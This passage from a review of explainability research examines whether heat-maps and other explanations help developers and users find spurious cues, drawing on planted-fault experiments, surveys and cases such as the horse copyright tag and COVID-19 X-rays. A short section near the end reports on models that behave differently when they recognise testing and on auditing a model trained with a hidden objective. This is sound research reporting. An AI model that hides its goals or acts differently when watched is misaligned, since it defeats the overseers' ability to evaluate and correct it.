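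In the repair experiment, ten workers each saw ten explanations from the original classifier and marked words that it should not use. The researchers removed those words, retrained the classifier separately for each worker, and passed each retrained classifier to five new workers. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues report that these did much better on the web pages than the original, which scored 57.3 percent, and that each took just under 11 minutes of work. Workers removed about 200 words when the program chose the messages and 157 when the messages were chosen at random.

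This is good evidence that people can use explanations to repair a model, because the researchers measured accuracy on pages the workers never saw. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group that removed the same number of words without seeing explanations. Given the random-region results in visual question answering, we can't assume that a repair works for the reason its designers had in mind. However, the workers largely agreed on what to remove, and at least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words.

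This procedure is difficult to apply to pictures. "Posting" is the same word in every message, but a patch of snow in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not solve the problem of how to select pictures. *Shared Interest* (2022) partly addresses this by scoring how well a model's reasoning matches people's. Analysts can use the scores to sort, rank and group a large collection of heat-maps instead of looking through them one by one.

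### Four faults and fifteen methods

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built four kinds of fault into image classifiers and tested 15 explanation methods on them, including LIME and Guided Backpropagation but not Grad-CAM.

| Fault | How the researchers produced it | What the heat-maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest | Importance on the background |
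| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures | Nearly the same maps as with the right labels |
| Lost weights | Replaced learned weights with random ones | Little change for Guided Backpropagation and similar methods |
| Unfamiliar pictures | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on something else | Often similar to the eye, but with the pixels ranked differently |

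The background fault was severe. The network classified 97 percent of pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo forest as if they contained birds or dogs. The researchers compared heat maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, on a scale where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. On a more lenient comparison, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

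Heat maps barely revealed mislabelled training pictures. When a picture had the wrong label in training, its map closely resembled the map from a network that had learned the right label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Developers face the same problem here as in the truck case, because the network uses the part of the picture showing the animal whether it has learned to label it a dog or a bird.

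For the clothing pictures, plain-gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and from one trained on handwritten digits had a visual similarity of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixels was about 0.001. A developer comparing the two overlays could easily and wrongly conclude that both networks had examined the garment in the same way.

Fifty-four people then played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat-maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Each person saw heat-maps made with one of three methods. One of these was SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of a picture and averages their gradient maps. The table gives the median ratings.

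| Model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants were least firm in rejecting the model with the spurious background, although the heat-maps showed this fault best. Most of them even noted that the maps did not highlight what they had expected. They rejected the models with wrong labels, lost weights or unfamiliar breeds mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, so a list of predictions would have served them about as well as the heat-maps for these faults.

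The ratings suggest that heat-maps helped somewhat with the spurious background, because two of the three groups rated that model two points below the sound one. But every participant saw heat-maps, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from them. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the dogs. Testers of a medical model might not be able to judge its labels this way.

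### Cues that the tester does not suspect

The same group then asked whether explanations reveal a cue that the tester hasn't been warned about. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

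They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to a single class: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes:

spurious score = share of these pictures that move to the cue's class once the cue is added.

If a network classes 100 hand X-rays as older children's, and pasting in the tag makes it move 90 of them to the youngest group, its score is 0.90. The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 and sound if it scored below 0.1.

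The researchers then made heat-maps for pictures that contained the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A useful method's heat-maps should match the ideal map closely for the faulty network, which uses the tag, and poorly for the sound one, which ignores it.

| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Knees, faulty | Knees, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
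| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag for both the faulty and the sound networks. For the dog pictures, the plain gradient maps resembled the tag-only map slightly more when the network ignored the tag. A developer who suspected the tag and checked a heat-map would often see the suspicion confirmed whether or not it was true. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

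The researchers also compared the two networks' maps for pictures without the tag, since these are what the engineer would probably have. Guided Backpropagation's maps were fairly similar (0.64 to 0.75), so they would be unlikely to alert anyone. The other methods' maps were less similar (0.32 to 0.42), but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods also fail to reveal the fault. The low similarity alone doesn't prove this, but the conclusion is reasonable because the engineer has no second network for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Two sound networks might also produce maps that differ as much.

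In the accompanying experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a model themselves. Some learned in advance which spurious cues to look out for and others did not. Besides SmoothGrad, the researchers tested a list of the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the tester has defined. These are the median ratings, from 1 to 5:

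| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. The researchers judge all the methods ineffective without a warning, which is fair if the aim is to stop a faulty model from being released. But people with SmoothGrad heat-maps rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people with predictions alone did not. Influential training pictures only made people more cautious about both models. A median of 3 means that testers were undecided, and an undecided tester may investigate further or let the model through.

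### Why a known cue is easier to find

Someone who suspects the hospital tag can choose an X-ray that contains it, request the map for the class that the tag might favour, and check whether the tag's corner is highlighted. Without that suspicion, they have to come across an image with the cue, look at the map for the right class, and recognise that the highlighted feature should not count as evidence for that class. The last step may need an expert. The students knew that snow is not part of a wolf, but a bright line on an X-ray could be a sign of disease or a mark produced by the scanner.

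False alarms make discovery harder still. Suppose a network has 20 features that could be spurious, such as borders, tags and lighting, and uses one of them. A heat-map highlights the used feature 90 percent of the time and each unused one 40 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but the maps of the sound networks show that the rate for unused features can be high. If a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the network uses the tag, seeing the tag highlighted raises the probability to 69 percent. A developer with no particular suspicion can expect to see 8.5 highlighted features, each with only about a one in nine chance of being the one the network uses.

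A developer can also test a suspicion without a heat-map, by pasting the tag into other pictures and counting how many predictions change. The researchers had used this test to establish that their networks were faulty. It measures the effect on the output directly, so it is better evidence than a coloured corner on a heat-map. The map is most useful for suggesting what to test, and in the example it shortens the list from 20 features to eight or nine. It can't shorten the list in this way when the cue has no distinct location, such as a blur or a colour cast across the whole picture.

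*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues after all. It proposes a computed measure for comparing different types of explanation. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains the information, but not whether a tester would notice it without a warning. Some participants saw the highlighted background and still remained undecided.

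### Data scientists who explained a fault away

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company use explanation tools on data that contained deliberate faults. The tools chart how facts such as age and education affect a prediction of income, so this is evidence about developers and explanations in general, not about heat-maps.

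The researchers introduced six common problems and asked a question about each. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but participants found only 2.5 of the six on average.

| Problem | Found by, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may no longer apply | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases are not enough to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
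| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 |
| One employer listed under several names | 1 |

Most people found two of the problems, which can be spotted with little help from a chart. The other four were flaws in the data that a careful reader could have questioned after seeing the charts, but participants found them in only 11 of 44 opportunities. The filled-in ages caused a sharp peak in predicted income at age 38. One participant commented: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

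In a larger survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them charts with the names of the facts rearranged, so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But they were about as confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and no less willing to use the model. About two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness favourably.

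By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, trust that persists after such a change is at least partly unwarranted. Some participants said they trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used. The researchers saw less of this among more experienced data scientists. People also read the charts of a model designed to be simple more accurately than charts made afterwards to explain a complex model.

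### Developers with many kinds of explanation

Developers of image classifiers did better in an experiment that gave them more than heat-maps. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, built an interface that combined SmoothGrad maps with a table of the model's errors, an expert's notes on each class, and short texts naming the features behind the predictions. Online workers had named the features by describing what the heat-maps highlighted. Users could search for a feature such as "cactus" and see how often it occurred with each prediction and how often those predictions were right.

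Eighteen practitioners with varying experience in computer vision each spent an hour with a classifier for ten species of bird. The researchers had chosen its training pictures to produce several faults. For example, cacti appeared in all the pictures of Gila woodpeckers and in no others. The pine grosbeaks were all red males, so the model failed on the yellow females.

Participants found 3.5 faults on average, and some experienced ones found up to seven. A fault counted fully only if the participant also proposed a suitable correction, such as collecting pictures of female grosbeaks. Nobody carried out the corrections, so the experiment can't show whether they would have raised accuracy. Everyone used the same interface, and near the end of each session the researchers steered participants towards four specific failures. The results therefore show how many faults developers can find with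 many aids and some prompting, but not how much the heat-maps contributed.

Participants didn't think to look for faults behind correct answers until the researchers nudged them. Like most people who debug software, they started from errors. But if a model recognises a woodpecker by the cactus in the image, and the bird is a woodpecker, the correct answer hides the fault. This is a serious gap, because test scores can't reveal such faults, and Ribeiro and colleagues had recommended explanations for finding them.

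The model mistook a lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker just once, and only two participants, both experienced, proposed a plausible cause. Others complained that they had no similar errors to compare it with. These developers had a single picture and a single map, which put them almost in the position of a user. Some participants also misread explanations in a way that fitted what they already believed, and so diagnosed faults that weren't there.

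Experience in computer vision generally helped participants find faults, and those who found one or none often didn't know where to begin. But three of the most experienced participants also found fewer than two faults, because they weren't interested in which features the model used. The researchers left these three out of their plots, which makes the benefit of experience look more consistent than it was.

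### A lead to follow or a reason to stop

A developer can tolerate many more false leads than a user because the developer can test each one. In the example with 20 possible cues, a developer spends ten minutes on each highlighted feature, pasting it into pictures and counting how many predictions change. Testing all the highlighted features takes about an hour and a half and has a 90 percent chance of finding the fault. A user who rejected an output for each highlighted feature would be acting on a false alarm about eight times in nine, and would have no way to find out.

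Developers can also wait until they see a pattern across several cases. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes how engineers can infer a weakness of the model from surprising cases with a similar cause. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, an earlier paper, presents a method that also repairs the model. As Adebayo and colleagues summarise it, the method identifies associations that a model may have learned, determines which are spurious, and adds altered training data to counteract them. Users can't make such a repair because they have neither the training data nor any means of changing the model.

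These experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and none involved a current vision-language model. Developers can still test such a model by pasting a tag into a picture and asking the same question again. A fair test of heat-maps would therefore give one group only this method and another group both this method and heat-maps, with equal time. It would also have to include models without faults, because otherwise a tool that made people suspicious of every model would appear to work.

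The developer's advantages don't help if the search for faults stops at the heat-map. A developer who looks through a few heat-maps, sees the colour on the birds and approves the model has relied on how an explanation looks, just as a user does when accepting "pickup" because the map covers the truck. The developer's mistake also has wider consequences, because the approval applies to every output the model goes on to produce.

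## Surveys, interviews and case reports: who uses explanations in practice

Organisations that build models mostly give explanations to the developers who test and approve the models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams didn't use explanations yet. Most of the rest came from members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together to agree on good practice.

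Where organisations did use explanations, the most common audience was engineers, who checked before release whether a model relied on sensible features. Explanations went to engineers in five of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list as examples, and to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None went to the applicants or customers affected by the decisions.

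Professionals who can overrule a model, such as loan officers, count as users when studying reliance, and some of them did have access to explanations. Moderators, for instance, could see which word had counted most towards flagging a post. But one organisation that worked with lenders generated its explanations only after the decision-makers had chosen whether to override the model.

The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations from end users. Explanations often differed from what experts considered good reasons, so some organisations had an expert check them first. An engineer can investigate such a difference, but it would only confuse a customer. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some risked leaking private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea what an explanation was for, and sometimes they provided one just because executives wanted it.

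An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was slow, and many of the customers it returned were outliers who influenced everyone's premium even though they resembled very few drivers.

One company used heat-maps on videos of drivers' faces. When its model reported a smile that wasn't there, engineers could work out the cause from the maps if they had only a few videos. The company also found that a detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The company could not extend this analysis to 100 million frames. Averaging the maps was useless, since a pixel that shows a mouth in one frame may show a window in the next.

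### Surveys since 2019

In later surveys, practitioners show more interest in helping users, but mostly as a goal. Practitioners in *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) used explanations to diagnose bad results, such as irrelevant search hits, and hoped to raise end users' trust. The researchers call this a shift from earlier surveys, in which developers mainly wanted to diagnose their own models. In *Position* (2026), 34 researchers and practitioners each described a recent project that involved explanations. Twenty named trust as a goal, 18 named debugging, and only three named compliance with regulations. These answers don't show whether users benefited.

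*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, reports that practitioners increasingly adapt the output of methods such as LIME to show what matters to a particular audience. This may make explanations easier to read, but it also lets the people who build a system choose what users see. Weller had this worry about explanations that mainly serve the company.

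*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) also reports a gap between developers and users. Developers in the study used explanations to examine individual wrong predictions. Some users didn't know such explanations existed, because their tools had none. One participant who had used heat-maps in radiology complained that a highlight at the base of the lungs did not show why the system had predicted collapsed lung tissue rather than fluid around the lung.

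Even developers may get less from explanations than their frequency of use implies. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) concludes from its surveys that developers are a promising audience, but suggests that experienced ones may use explanation tools to confirm what they already believe. This is only tentative evidence, because the surveyed tools were not designed for debugging and many respondents were beginners. It is consistent with the controlled tests, in which people found a cue more easily after a warning.

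### What users of a bird app wanted

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews of about an hour each with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Their knowledge of birds ranged from none to expert. Some didn't know that Merlin used AI, while others worked with AI every day.

Each user saw three identifications that Merlin had really made: a correct one, an error that an experienced birder might make, and an error that no person would make. Four kinds of explanation accompanied them:

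- a heat-map
- similar photographs from the training data
- a list of features such as "long beak", with a number for how much each counted
- boxes that matched parts of the bird to parts of training photographs

The researchers had no access to Merlin's models and designed all the explanations themselves. The interviews therefore show which formats people like, but not whether real explanations in those formats would help them.

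Before seeing any explanation, eight of the 20 participants asked to see the app's confidence. Others wanted help checking an answer. One wanted the app to mark the seconds of a recording in which it had detected a species, because several birds often sing at once. A few had already tested the app by playing it the sounds of other animals, or by removing the location from a picture to see whether the answer changed.

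Heat-maps got the most mixed reviews. Some users found them intuitive, and some thought they showed how the app had gone wrong. Ten called them too coarse or uninformative, and users commonly remarked, "It's just highlighting the bird". One user asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Fourteen users named the matched parts as a favourite, because birders also identify a species by its parts.

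Seven users said they would use explanations to decide when to believe the app, but twice as many wanted to learn to identify birds without it. Two worried that a convincing explanation could make people more likely to believe a misidentification. A user trying to learn would then remember the wrong bird.

### A workshop on trust in vision-language models

Researchers have seldom asked users what they need from vision-language models. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with eight students and staff at a university in Berlin. Participants worked in pairs. One person watched a short video and read a description of it to a blindfolded partner, who answered questions such as what someone had done with a plate. GPT-4o, used here as a language model, received the same description, while Video-LLaMA, a small vision-language model, received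 the video.

The blindfolded players and GPT-4o each answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. Video-LLaMA scored about 30 percent when it had both the video and the description. It mentioned objects that weren't there and often described the scene instead of answering. Participants found GPT-4o's answers "more believable" even when those answers were wrong.

Chiatti and colleagues warn that people may stop using a helpful system after a few poor answers, but distrusting Video-LLaMA was appropriate. Its believable wrong answers are more troubling, because their fluent wording gave participants a reason to accept them that was unrelated to the video.

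Participants also reviewed sketches of an app for studying trust. The app would show a model's answer with a scene graph, a diagram of the objects in the video and the relations between them. Participants rated the graph and the text equally important, and 71 percent wanted both on one page. The workshop didn't test heat-maps or whether a graph helps anyone spot a wrong answer. The participants were eight people from one university, so their responses can suggest what to study next but don't show what users in general want.

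### Wishes and measured benefits

Most of the bird app's users wanted to learn from explanations, and this wish has the best experimental support, from the category-learning studies that Müller reviewed. The request to mark the relevant seconds of a recording is also well founded, because arrows on X-rays helped less trained physicians. Confidence scores have less support, because they did not make decisions more accurate in the income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, though a birder may gain more from them by leaving doubtful birds unidentified.

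Popularity was a poor guide to which format worked best. In *HIVE*, two networks both explained their answers by matching parts of pictures, but one helped people spot errors in bird identification far more than the other, and users can't tell from a sketch which of the two they would get. Practitioners also want to ask follow-up questions. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), 24 of 26 people who used explanations in healthcare and policy wanted some form of dialogue. The closest measured evidence that dialogue helps comes from the secret-picture game, where a system's answers to related questions helped players more than its attention maps did.

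Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* named heat-maps and confidence levels as the most essential information. One said the map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". The 2024 melanoma trial showed that such confidence can rise without a measurable gain in accuracy.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known developer anecdote concerns a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local patterns in a picture and passes the summary to a simple classifier. They scored almost the same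 on horses, 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

The heat-maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the output score f(x) and passes it backwards through the model, dividing it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score:

Σ R(p) = f(x), with the sum over all pixels p.

The highest shares were on the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the older classifier they were on a small tag in the bottom left corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to test whether the tag mattered.

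| Picture | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Classified as a horse | Not recognised as a horse |
| Sports car on a meadow | Classified as a horse | Not classified as a horse |

The edits established the fault, but the maps showed the researchers which corner to edit, and nobody seems to have suspected the tags before. The case shows that heat-maps can reveal a spurious cue. However, the faulty classifier was not a deep network, and removing the tag left the deep network's output virtually unchanged.

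The same paper does report a fault in the deep network, which the researchers missed when they inspected heat-maps for all 20 categories. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue strips, and the network learned to use them as a sign of an aeroplane.

They found the strips with a program that computes a heat-map for every picture in a category and groups the maps by similarity, so that a person can look at the groups instead of thousands of single maps. For the older classifier's horse pictures, the program produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. For the aeroplane pictures, the heat-maps in one group highlighted the border. Changing how the border space was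 filled strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault.

The company with the driver videos had considered grouping its maps too. Grouping reduces the work of interpreting maps, but people still have to work out what each group shows, and they can mistake a spurious group for a sensible one.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learned. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore perfectly separated positive X-rays from negative ones.

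The first evidence of a fault was that the networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, compared with new X-rays from the original sources. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

Heat-maps then suggested what the networks were using. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted arrows, the edges of the picture, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. Someone who saw only a map that highlighted the lungs could have approved the model.

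DeGrave and colleagues checked these leads with two more methods. They trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble the positive set, and vice versa. This network changed how cloudy the lungs looked, but it also added and removed the letters. They then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative picture. Letters typical of the positive set raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the swap changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The random patches were a control, like the random regions in VQA training.

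Neither heat-maps nor outside data would have been enough alone. A model can ignore the disease and still perform well on outside data if it relies on a cue that occurs in both sets of hospitals. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either source, so they could use it as a shortcut wherever more men than women had COVID-19.

Other cues are properties of the whole image, so a heat map cannot mark their location. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show that the contrast and sharpness of a COVID-19 X-ray can act as shortcuts, because they depend on the machine and its settings. A heat map for a model that uses these shortcuts may still highlight the lungs, because a difference in sharpness can be as visible there as anywhere else.

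Some reports do not test what their heat maps suggest. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted relevant areas in correctly detected cases. A finer method also highlighted tubes, wires and annotations, "possibly" because the model relied on them. The map alone cannot show whether it did, because a map can highlight a tag that the model ignores, as the tests on sound models showed. Editing out the wires would help to settle the question.

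### Why success stories mislead

Published cases come from people who found a problem. Suppose 100 teams inspect heat-maps, 40 of their models rely on a spurious cue, and ten of those 40 teams find it from the maps. The other 30 don't know they missed anything, so they have nothing to report. The literature may then contain ten successes and no failures, even though the maps exposed the cue in only one in four of the affected models. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The blue strips are a rare case in which researchers discovered that they had missed something, and they did so only because they had a second method.

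The cases also tend to involve cues that are easy to recognise once pointed out, such as a copyright tag that a model used to identify horses. Experiments with planted faults give a better estimate of the success rate because they include the people who find nothing.

### AI laboratories

Developers of large language models also use explanations mainly in-house, though seldom as heat-maps. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes internal features linked to the model's recognition that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed these features, an intervention that a heat-map does not include, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

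In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams investigate a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Three teams discovered the goal, using techniques that included examining the model's internal features, testing its behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team, like users, had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. In 2025, users of reasoning models saw written reasoning, often summarised, which is closer to the explanations in Sieker and colleagues' experiment than to anything the auditors used.

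### What the law requires

European law requires explanations for several audiences. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or medical devices, to make the systems transparent enough for deploying organisations to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act also lets people affected by certain decisions ask the deploying organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

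According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not prescribe heat-maps, but it requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard or override its output, and that the system's design helps them stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.
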